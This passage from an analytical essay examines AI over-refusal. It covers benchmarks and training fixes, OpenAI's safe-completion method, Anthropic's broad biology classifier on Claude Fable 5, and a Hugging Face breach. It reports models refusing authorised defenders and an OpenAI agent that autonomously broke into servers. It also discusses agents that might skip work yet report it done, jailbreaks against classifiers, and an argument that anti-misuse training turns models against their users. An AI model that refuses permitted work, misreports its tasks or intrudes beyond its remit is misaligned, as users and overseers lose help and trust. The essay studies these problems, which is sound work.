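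They also compared the model's internal representations of the requests. Harmful and harmless-but-alarming requests were visibly separate at the 13th layer but overlapped more and more in later layers, so the model seems to lose a distinction it made earlier. Their remedy leaves the training on harmful examples unchanged. It removes the part of each harmless example's gradient that lies along the shared refusal directions and trains the model to keep the two groups of representations apart.

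Wang and colleagues instead studied models after training, and they think overlapping representations are not the main cause. They examined *attention heads*, the components that control how much each earlier word influences the current position. In harmless requests with alarming words, the noun that shows the request is harmless, such as "process", received less attention than nouns in other requests. Strengthening that attention alone didn't solve the problem. They then identified a small group of heads that react strongly to harmless nouns in alarming sentences, and weakened those heads whenever the first token of the response indicated a likely refusal.

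On Qwen2.5-7B, this gave a compliance score of 0.87 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.34 for a standard safety-tuned version. The safety score was slightly lower, at 0.92 instead of 0.95.

Both explanations may be right, since training could produce the sensitive heads through the pull that Chen and colleagues describe. But all of these models are small and open, and the causes may differ in the much larger models that most people use.

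### Tone of voice and background noise

A request's emotional tone can affect whether a model refuses it. *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) added first-person statements of emotion to requests without changing the task. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.2% to 21.4%. The model complied with none of the harmful requests, with or without the added emotion, so the extra refusals did not make it safer in this test. Some responses offered reassurance without answering the question, which is a poor result for someone asking for help in an emergency.

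Models that listen to speech must also account for background sounds, which can change what a sentence means. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines alarming spoken requests with background sounds that make them harmless, such as those of a game, a sports event or an emergency response. Human annotators judged 92.0% of a sample harmful without the background and 95.3% harmless with it. Twelve audio models refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the combined recordings.

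When the researchers also gave the models a written description of the background, every model refused less often. This suggests that much of the over-refusal came from the models' failure to use the background sounds. Telling a model to reason step by step about the whole scene also cut refusals, from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio and from 31.2% to 5.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. A system prompt that stressed safety raised refusal rates, some to as high as 100%.

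It is less clear that a model should always accept such context, because anyone can play a recording of a sports crowd behind a harmful request. The written labels treat the background as true, but a deployed model usually can't check it.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

These methods all leave the model to choose between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a part of GPT-5's training in which OpenAI changed that choice. A *safe completion* gives as much help as the safety policy permits, and the training scores the safety of the answer, not the acceptability of the request.

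In the paper's main example, a user asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material reliably from a distance. The question is dual-use, since either a fireworks technician or someone building a bomb might ask it. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had refusal training, answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise. It refused when the user asked how to light the material at a distance and requested the same figures. Its response depended on the wording, although the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

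GPT-5 partially answered the first version. It declined to give the figures or calculate the chance of a misfire, but referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data sheets and certified firing systems. It also offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers or a circuit model without numbers. A licensed technician could find this somewhat useful, and it gives a bomb-maker much less help than o3's answer did.

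The training has two stages. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives each request with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. It can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest alternatives. Another model removes unsafe examples. The model being trained then learns from the rest without seeing the policy text, so it has to learn to recall and apply the policy.

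In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer receives the reward

r = h · s

where s is a safety score from 0 to 1 and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a clear explanation. The invented scores below show how the formula ranks four answers to a dual-use question.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
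| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

A bare refusal earns little reward, which discourages over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, which is the "fix the requirement first" approach. But the formula trades safety against helpfulness. In the last row, a small breach of the policy earns more than full compliance because the added helpfulness outweighs the lost safety. A reward that strictly enforced the policy would be zero for any answer with s below 1. The softer version probably makes training easier, since the model can learn from answers that are nearly right, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model stays within the policy.

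OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy ruled out anything that looked like advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new one restricts answers that would make harm materially easier to carry out. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not a targeted procedure. If a user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

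### GPT-5 compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, and another model graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful.

The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. The researchers therefore trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. Safe-completion training again made answers to dual-use requests safer. Safety on malicious requests stayed about the same overall but declined slightly for those about illicit behaviour.

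Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the last column, ties count for neither model.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Answer judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The unsafe answers that GPT-5 still gave were also less serious than o3's. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

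This is good evidence that refusing outright was often more restrictive than OpenAI's policy required. The gains in helpfulness are harder to interpret. On malicious requests, the smaller safe-completion model scored more than one point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a response with safety education scores 2, so part of the gain came from more informative refusals. The automatic grading also averaged helpfulness over safe answers only, and the two models did not answer exactly the same requests safely.

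In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) try to get similar behaviour without retraining by adjusting a model's internal activity as it writes. When a request triggers the model's tendency to refuse, the method first strengthens that tendency, then gradually shifts the response towards an explanation and a safe alternative. They also measure a *leakage rate*, the share of unsafe answers among those that offer an alternative. Developers need this figure because an alternative can itself contain harmful detail.

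### When partial answers add up

A user could ask for a dangerous procedure in pieces and end up with most of it, even if each answer stays just within the policy. Delta-shields have the same weakness, since they limit the risk of each step and not the total. The safe-completion reward scores one answer to one prompt, so it cannot account for what a user has already collected in other conversations or from other models.

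A risk budget like the one in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield would address this in principle. But the developer would need to know how much each answer contributes to the eventual harm, and nobody can calculate that for a paragraph of text. Judging the whole conversation would help against a user who asks for everything in one chat, but it would also lead to more refusals for people who have long, legitimate conversations about a sensitive subject.

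The best reply is that safe completions leave out the details a harmful user needs. If harm requires exact quantities, settings or working code, a user can't get them by collecting general overviews. The policy's ban on making harm materially easier follows this reasoning. *WildSEEK* (2026) grades language models by a stricter standard, failing any answer that brings a harmful user measurably closer to the goal, even if it contains only a partial recipe. A model graded this way would have to refuse more, but its partial answers would give a harmful user less to combine.

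Later tests suggest that leaving out operational detail is not enough. For *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. They tested 20 models and sorted the answers to the dual-use versions by type.

| Type of answer to a dual-use request | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| General answer on the original topic | 58% |
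| Direct answer to the request | 52% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 19% |

General answers could still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Models may also have given them to the more dangerous requests, which could explain why they did worse than direct answers. Another language model graded the answers, and its severity scores for dual-use answers differed from human scores by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Even so, the gap between 58% and 19% is large, and it is a reason to prefer the kind of help in GPT-5's fireworks answer, such as the checklist for suppliers, over a vaguer version of what the user asked for.

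Small changes in wording can also still affect whether a model answers safely. Uppaal and colleagues gave the models five phrasings of each dual-use request. All five answers were safe in 53% of cases and all five were unsafe in 21%. In the remaining 25%, the answers were mixed, so a persistent user could often get an unsafe answer by rephrasing. GPT-5.4 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness. When asked separately about requests it had answered unsafely, it usually classified them correctly as calling for a limited answer or a refusal. Its main problem was keeping to that limit while writing the answer.

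Each of these tests used a single question. They show that one partial answer can be harmful, but they do not measure how much a user could assemble from many individually harmless answers.

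## The biology classifier on Claude Fable 5

Safe-completion training lets the model writing the answer judge how much to give. Some developers add a *safety classifier*, a separate, smaller model that inspects requests or answers and triggers a block or a switch to a weaker model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifier stopped almost every biology request, as the company intended. Two months later, a retrained classifier let most everyday questions through. Anthropic explained both decisions in some detail, so readers can consider how much of the original block was necessary for safety.

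### Why Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When they detect one, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*.

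Earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic gives the example of adeno-associated viruses, which are used to deliver gene therapies. Without specific training for the task, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's shell. Gene therapists need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

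In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic judged that the model could help make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons but fell short of the company's threshold for novel ones. It said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) adds that harmful and legitimate work can look the same. Scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. An attacker can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research. The launch classifier blocked harmful and dual-use requests, plus a *safety margin* of requests that were very likely benign. Developing a more precise classifier first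 would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and Anthropic preferred to let people in other fields use the model in the meantime.

### What users and testers encountered

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. This figure covers all topics, so it could be true even if the classifier triggered a fallback in every biology session, as long as fewer than 5% of sessions involved biology.

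*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. The gap is due entirely to refusals, so Fable 5 must have refused more than a third of the questions. These are exam questions, and answering them probably wouldn't have helped an attacker much.

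The fallback made the block much less harmful to performance on this test, since the combined score was the second highest on the benchmark. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks, the classifiers intervened in about 35% of cases. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The testers had to search separate log entries to find out which model had done the work.

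Users can trigger a fallback without asking about biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes back, and the same passage may then trigger another fallback. For developers using Anthropic's API, a flagged request stops unless they have set up a fallback.

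### The August update

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's *constitution*, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described benign uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, the retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

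Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and give clinicians more help. Dual-use requests, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

If at most 5% of sessions had biology fallbacks at launch, and the number of such sessions fell by the same 85% as the fallbacks themselves, then at most 0.75% of sessions would have had them afterwards. But it is not entirely clear which requests the 85% covers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the next version of the model, applies the figure only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, it does not reflect what professional biologists experienced, since their research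 requests still went to Opus.

Anthropic also uses the term "false positive" in a narrower sense than usual. It counts one only when a classifier fires on content outside its scope, and the scope includes dual-use research. If a virologist developing a vaccine asks a dual-use question and the classifier blocks it, the block counts as a correct detection even though the request was acceptable. Anthropic says that biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but those rates leave out blocks of this kind. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including those from legitimate researchers. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

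### How likely harm must be to justify a block

Anthropic defended the launch block by comparing costs. It knew that false positives would frustrate legitimate users, but thought that misuse of biology could be catastrophic. We can turn this comparison into a rule. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the classifier can detect about it. Let c_fp be the cost of blocking an acceptable request and c_fn the cost of letting a harmful one through. The expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) · c_fp, and the expected cost of allowing is p · c_fn. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

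p · c_fn > (1 − p) · c_fp

or equivalently when

p > c_fp / (c_fp + c_fn)

If letting a harmful request through is as bad as blocking 99,999 acceptable ones, the classifier should block any request with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful. This rule puts usefulness and harm on a single scale instead of setting a safety requirement first. But nobody knows the real value of c_fn, the weight given to letting a harmful request through, for a biological weapon, and a developer can justify a very broad block by assuming a large enough number.

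The fallback affects both costs. Most users would rather get an answer from Opus than a refusal, so c_fp is lower. If a fallback is a tenth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold in the example drops to about 1 in a million. A good fallback model is therefore a reason to block more requests, which supports Anthropic's decision to start with a broad classifier.

But c_fn falls too, because it includes only the harm that Fable's answer would add to what an attacker could already do with Opus. If the weaker model is nearly as good at a dangerous task, switching to it prevents little harm unless it has safeguards of its own. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, and that Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards. On tasks like this, most of the protection probably has to come from Opus's own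 safeguards, which can block a request after Fable sends it to Opus.

### Ten malicious requests in a million

Malicious requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are acceptable. As an invented example, suppose that a million biology requests include 10 malicious ones, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 acceptable requests and about 10 malicious ones, so about one blocked request in a thousand would be malicious.

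That ratio does not prove that the classifier is too strict. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious is well worth blocking. If letting a malicious request through were only 100 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one, the threshold would be 1 in 101, and the same request would not be worth blocking. So people who agree about the classifier's error rates may still disagree about whether it is too strict, because they disagree about how bad each kind of error is.

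A 99% detection rate offers less protection against someone who keeps trying, as with software agents that retry blocked calls. An attacker who finds a phrasing that works can also reuse it. Anthropic therefore tests its classifiers on both ordinary requests and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

### Three ways to block less

The simplest way to block fewer requests is to raise the threshold so that the classifier acts only when it is more confident, but this lets more harm through. If the invented classifier's scores for acceptable and malicious requests follow two bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold until the classifier wrongly flags 0.15% of acceptable requests instead of 1% cuts false positives by 85%. It also raises the share of malicious requests it misses from 1% to about 4.6%.

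A classifier that is better at telling malicious requests from harmless ones could cut false positives by the same amount and still miss only 1% of malicious requests. It would have to detect distinctions the old one ignored, such as whether a question about a virus concerns a patient's symptoms or a change to the virus's genes.

A vaccine researcher and an attacker can send the same virology question, and a classifier whose only input is the question cannot tell them apart. In such cases, the developer needs information about the user.

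The table extends the invented example to a case where 90% of biology requests are elementary and 10% are research-level. The threshold is still 1 in 100,000, or 10 per million.

| Group of requests | Malicious requests per million | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| All biology requests, if the classifier detects only the topic | 10.09 | block |
| Elementary questions | 0.1 | allow |
| Research-level questions from unknown users | 100 | block |
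| Research-level questions from verified biologists | 1 | allow |

A classifier that detects only the topic has to block every biology request, because the average risk is just above the threshold. If it can recognise elementary questions, it can allow 90% of the requests at the same threshold, and verification then allows some of the rest. The June block and the August update could therefore both have been right at the same threshold, if Anthropic could not reliably separate elementary from research-level requests in June but could in August.

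### Did the August update let more harm through?

Anthropic says the new classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. The 85% reduction alone doesn't establish this, because a higher threshold could also have produced it. But new rules and new training data would normally change how a classifier ranks requests, not just its threshold. Anthropic also checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but a classifier that generally triggers could still miss more of this content than the old one did.

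A direct test would run both classifiers on the same harmful requests, which neither was trained on, and compare how many each one missed. The old classifier would miss very few because it blocks nearly all of biology. A fairer test of discrimination would first raise the old classifier's threshold until it wrongly blocked as few acceptable requests as the new one. If the new classifier then missed fewer harmful requests, better discrimination would explain at least part of the improvement.

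Because the update made it easier to ask elementary and medical questions, the harmful requests in the test should include dangerous projects split into textbook questions and requests from attackers posing as patients or doctors. Testers should also try new jailbreaks, because a retrained classifier may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Similar tests of the old and new biology classifiers would be more convincing than the company's own assurance.

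Most of the change probably comes from better distinguishing dangerous questions from harmless ones. The launch classifier seems to have flagged questions largely by topic, and telling a question about a blood test from one about redesigning a virus should not be very hard. The change probably still adds some risk, because Fable 5 now answers questions that used to go to a weaker model, and an attacker may find some of those answers useful.

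### Access for verified biologists

At launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers access to Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. In late August, it reported enrolling the first participants in an access program developed with the US government. Other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models.

By the release of Fable 5.1, this had become the Life Sciences Verification Program. Participants use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, so the classifier still applies to them but is more permissive. The company initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to extend access to others.

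Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public model still has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos through the recently expanded program.

By then, the safeguards had little effect on performance in at least one test of scientific work. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks that agents carry out on a computer, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. For a previous version, the company gave a standard error of about four points per model, so a gap of 0.7 points may be due to chance. The average also covers many fields, and the safeguards could hinder a drug developer much more.

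Verification also has drawbacks. Researchers have to apply and wait, and small laboratories may find it harder than large companies to prove who they are. An attacker could steal a verified account, or an approved researcher could misuse one. Partly for these reasons, developers tend to combine verification with monitoring. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which some organisations may be unable to accept. It is introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure instead.

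### Compared with the classifiers of 2025

Anthropic's previous classifiers interfered with far fewer users. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on examples generated from a written constitution, the same general approach as for Fable 5. These classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype withstood attacks well but refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers had to redesign it.

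Fable 5's launch figure of under 5% is not directly comparable. It counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and it includes the cybersecurity and anti-copying classifiers. A fallback also gives the user an answer, whereas the 2025 classifiers blocked the exchange. Still, any increase is probably due to the wider scope. The older system targeted dangerous weapons-related information, while Fable 5's launch classifier covered most of biology and chemistry. A wider scope makes it harder for an attacker to disguise a request, because the disguise is also likely to be about biology and trigger the classifier.

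### Was the broad block justified?

The best argument for the launch block is that Anthropic could correct false positives by retraining the classifier, as it did in August, but nobody could undo the release of a pathogen. Anthropic was also less sure than before about how dangerous the model was, and a broad block protects against some errors in that judgment.

The block should also be compared with realistic alternatives, such as delaying Fable 5 until Anthropic had a better classifier. Releasing the model without strong biology safeguards was not a realistic option. During a delay, everyone, including biologists, would have used Opus. The block therefore gave people in other fields a better model and left biologists almost no worse off than a delay would have, apart from the inconvenience of unexpected switches and charges.

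However, the August update suggests that most of the fallbacks at launch were unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard. The company had seen a prototype refuse too much in its 2025 work, so it could have started earlier on detailed exceptions for medicine and education. Announcing the restriction in advance does not reduce the harm to a doctor who gets a worse answer. Anthropic itself thinks AI has the greatest opportunity to benefit the world in biology and medicine.

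The block may also have reduced safety in some ways. Research on vaccines and treatments protects people against biological attacks as well as natural outbreaks, and it often depends on virology questions that Fable 5 still does not answer. Some researchers may have moved to other companies' models with weaker safeguards. Blocking cybersecurity work raises a similar problem for people who defend computer systems. The fallbacks also made it harder for outsiders to measure what the model could do, since many of their science results mixed answers from two models.

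The broad block seems defensible as a temporary measure. The argument that it was preferable to delaying the release was strongest in June, when a better classifier was still weeks or months away. That argument is weaker for the restrictions on professional biologists that remained in November. Anthropic cannot safely lift those restrictions by making the classifier more precise if legitimate and malicious researchers ask the same questions, so progress depends on how quickly it can verify people and how many it is willing to admit.

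## The Hugging Face breach and the safety cost of refusing defenders

Anthropic's biology block may have slowed research that protects people, but nobody can point to a vaccine it delayed. In cybersecurity, there is a documented case of safeguards hindering defence. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agent was an OpenAI model being tested with reduced safeguards. When Hugging Face's security team asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, the safeguards on those models blocked much of the work.

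### What the safeguards blocked

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team had a log of more than 17,000 events. A person reading one entry a minute would need about 280 hours. The team wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack using frontier models behind commercial APIs. The models had to read the attacker's actual commands, the code that exploited each flaw, and traces of the channel through which the attacker controlled the machines. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

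The team then turned to GLM-5.2, a downloadable open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The team ran the model on its own servers, so neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. The intruder had split up and encrypted many of its commands. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of these commands.

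Hugging Face did not name the refusing models at first, but its later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). An Opus model also takes over when Fable's classifier stops a request, so a fallback like the one for biology questions would probably not have helped much.

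These refusals seem consistent with how Anthropic designed its classifiers. Anthropic had re-released Fable 5 about two weeks earlier, after the US government lifted export controls it had imposed over a jailbreak for cybersecurity tasks. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocked that jailbreak in over 99% of cases. In a statement that The Stack quotes, Anthropic said it had deliberately set its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were likely benign. It said a request had to look "very clearly safe" to get through, a standard that a log full of working exploits does not meet.

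### How much time the refusals cost

Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the delay. The company writes that its team did "in hours what would usually take days", but this compares AI-assisted analysis with analysis by hand. In *The safety penalty*, an article for the security research group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) writes that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but also gives no figure.

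The last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered was on the afternoon of Monday, July 13. The company published its disclosure on Thursday, July 16, and wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The refusals, the switch to another model and the first full analysis therefore fit into about three days, so the refusals delayed the work by less than that. A few hours seems a reasonable guess, since Hugging Face's business is hosting open models and it could switch quickly. Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't. A company with no model of its own to fall back on would have had to do the blocked work by hand, which Hugging Face estimates takes days.

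It is also unclear whether the delay let the intruder do more damage. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) places the GLM-5.2 review after the team had contained the intrusion. But Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that a team fighting off an attack can't rely on tools that won't look at malicious code, or on a provider that might flag its account. Delangue has a commercial interest in open models. Still, time matters after containment too, because the team can't be sure it has revoked all the stolen credentials until it knows which ones the intruder took.

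OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for giving approved defenders more use of its models, and urged other defenders to apply (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*). The refusals came from Anthropic's models, so this doesn't change them. Hugging Face said that it was passing its experience on to the providers concerned and that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". But David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

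### A study of student defenders

One breach can't show how often this happens. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured refusals on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from an authorized defender. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open model Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. They detected refusals by searching the answers for typical refusal phrases, and also counted answers that deflected the question or were too general to use.

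The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The next table shows how the refusal rate varied with the wording. "Offensive terms" are words such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". "Authorisation" means a statement such as "I'm on the blue team", the usual name for the defenders.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| With offensive terms | 30.5% |
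| Without offensive terms | 11.2% |
| Stating authorisation | 21.8% |
| The same requests, reworded to leave the statement out | 13.7% |
| Not stating authorisation | 11.6% |
| With offensive terms and authorisation | 50.0% |
| With offensive terms, no authorisation | 28.7% |

The models refused requests with offensive terms 2.72 times as often as requests without them. They also refused more often when told that the work was authorised. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such statements may signal that a request is sensitive, or that the models have learned to associate them with jailbreaks, since attackers often claim to be security researchers.

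The models most often refused requests for system hardening (43.8%), which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them, followed by malware analysis (34.3%), vulnerability assessment (22.7%) and incident response (18.9%). They refused no requests for log analysis, the task that failed at Hugging Face, so the type of task is a poor guide to whether a safeguard will block it. The students' requests may have contained fewer working exploits, or the 2026 safeguards may be stricter about them.

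The study is good evidence that these models refused legitimate defenders, but some of its figures are based on very few requests. The reported rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained offensive terms, and only about ten of those also stated authorisation. The 50% refusal rate for that last group, the most striking figure in the table, probably comes from about five refusals.

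The same arithmetic suggests that only about one refused request in eight contained offensive terms. This fits another result in the study, in which Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier that used only offensive terms and statements of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models were therefore doing more than matching keywords, and they seem to have refused requests whose overall meaning was close to that of harmful ones. That is harder to fix than a list of words.

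The 2.72 figure also doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Campbell and colleagues sorted existing requests by whether certain words appeared. They describe the neutral requests as equivalent in meaning, but a student who writes "payload" is often asking for something different from one who doesn't. The result for authorisation is firmer because the researchers reworded the same requests. Leaving out the statement of authorisation removed about four-fifths of the gap.

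The study contains no requests from attackers, so it can't show how much harm the same refusals would have prevented. The three models are also old. Each student request was a single message, whereas a defender in 2026 would more likely use an agent that works through a long task.

Campbell and colleagues expect agents to fare worse, because an agent can't rephrase a refused request and may fail without telling anyone. The claim about rephrasing is too strong, since one small model behind Baheri and Wei's shield often recovered after a blocked call. Silent failure is a more serious worry. If an agent skips hardening one server because a model refused, then reports the job as done, the server stays vulnerable and nobody knows to check it.

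### How refusing too much can reduce safety

In the disk-cleaning example, an agent that always halted was useless but safe. In all the formal methods, forbidding more may likewise waste effort, but it never makes a violation of the requirement more likely, because the requirement covers only what the constrained system does. If the aim is to reduce successful attacks in the world, refusing a request can raise the risk, since someone else's attack may succeed because a defender didn't get an answer. The developer therefore has to count the harm from refusing as well as the harm from answering.

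Refusals could reduce safety most directly by depriving defenders of help. A first-hand account from Hugging Face and a study of real requests provide strong evidence that defenders do lose help this way. The evidence that anyone suffered a worse attack as a result is weak. Hugging Face lost some hours or days of analysis, but nobody has shown that the intruder benefited.

Users may also move to models with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face did, and others soon recommended it. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide on Hugging Face's blog, tells security teams to set up an open model before they need one. Bianco advises teams to track how often their models refuse, and to keep a fallback or use a model that doesn't refuse. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports fears that American safeguards could drive security customers to Chinese companies.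 One company's switch and this advice show that the incentive exists, but not how many customers have left.

A provider that hosts a model can watch for misuse and cut off an attacker, but it can't do either with a downloaded copy. However, a security team that downloads GLM-5.2 isn't the user a provider needs to watch, and keeping stolen credentials in-house is a real advantage. Any harm from its switch to a downloaded model would be indirect, for example if demand from defenders paid for better unguarded models that attackers then used as well. I think this is plausible only as a slow effect, and there are no measurements of it.

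The remaining danger is that people stop seeing a reason to keep safeguards on. The evidence for this is good for permission prompts, which many Claude Code users switched off, but for refusals it is mostly opinion, such as Sacks's post. Political pressure has also favored stronger safeguards. A month before the breach, the government had pulled Fable 5 from distribution because its cybersecurity safeguards looked too weak.

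### Whether misuse safeguards turn models against their users

Siméon Campos makes a more radical argument in *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* (simeon_c, 2026), posted in November. He claims that training a model to resist misuse can make it act against the people it works for. Researchers call such behavior *misalignment*, as opposed to *misuse*, in which a model does what a harmful user wants.

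Campos starts from the difficulty of making a model resist jailbreaks. Attackers try thousands of approaches, far more than any human has to withstand, so training has to produce resistance that holds across all kinds of prompts. Campos thinks resistance this broad can't be limited to refusals, and that it becomes part of the model's values and leaves the model "paranoid" about anything close to a forbidden subject, including its own user's honest requests. He compares the effect to trauma.

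An incident involving his cofounder, known as davidad, prompted the post. Campos gives few details in it, except that davidad heard the "functional equivalent" of what the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* says when it refuses an astronaut's order. Campos regards the incident as a direct consequence of the safeguards.

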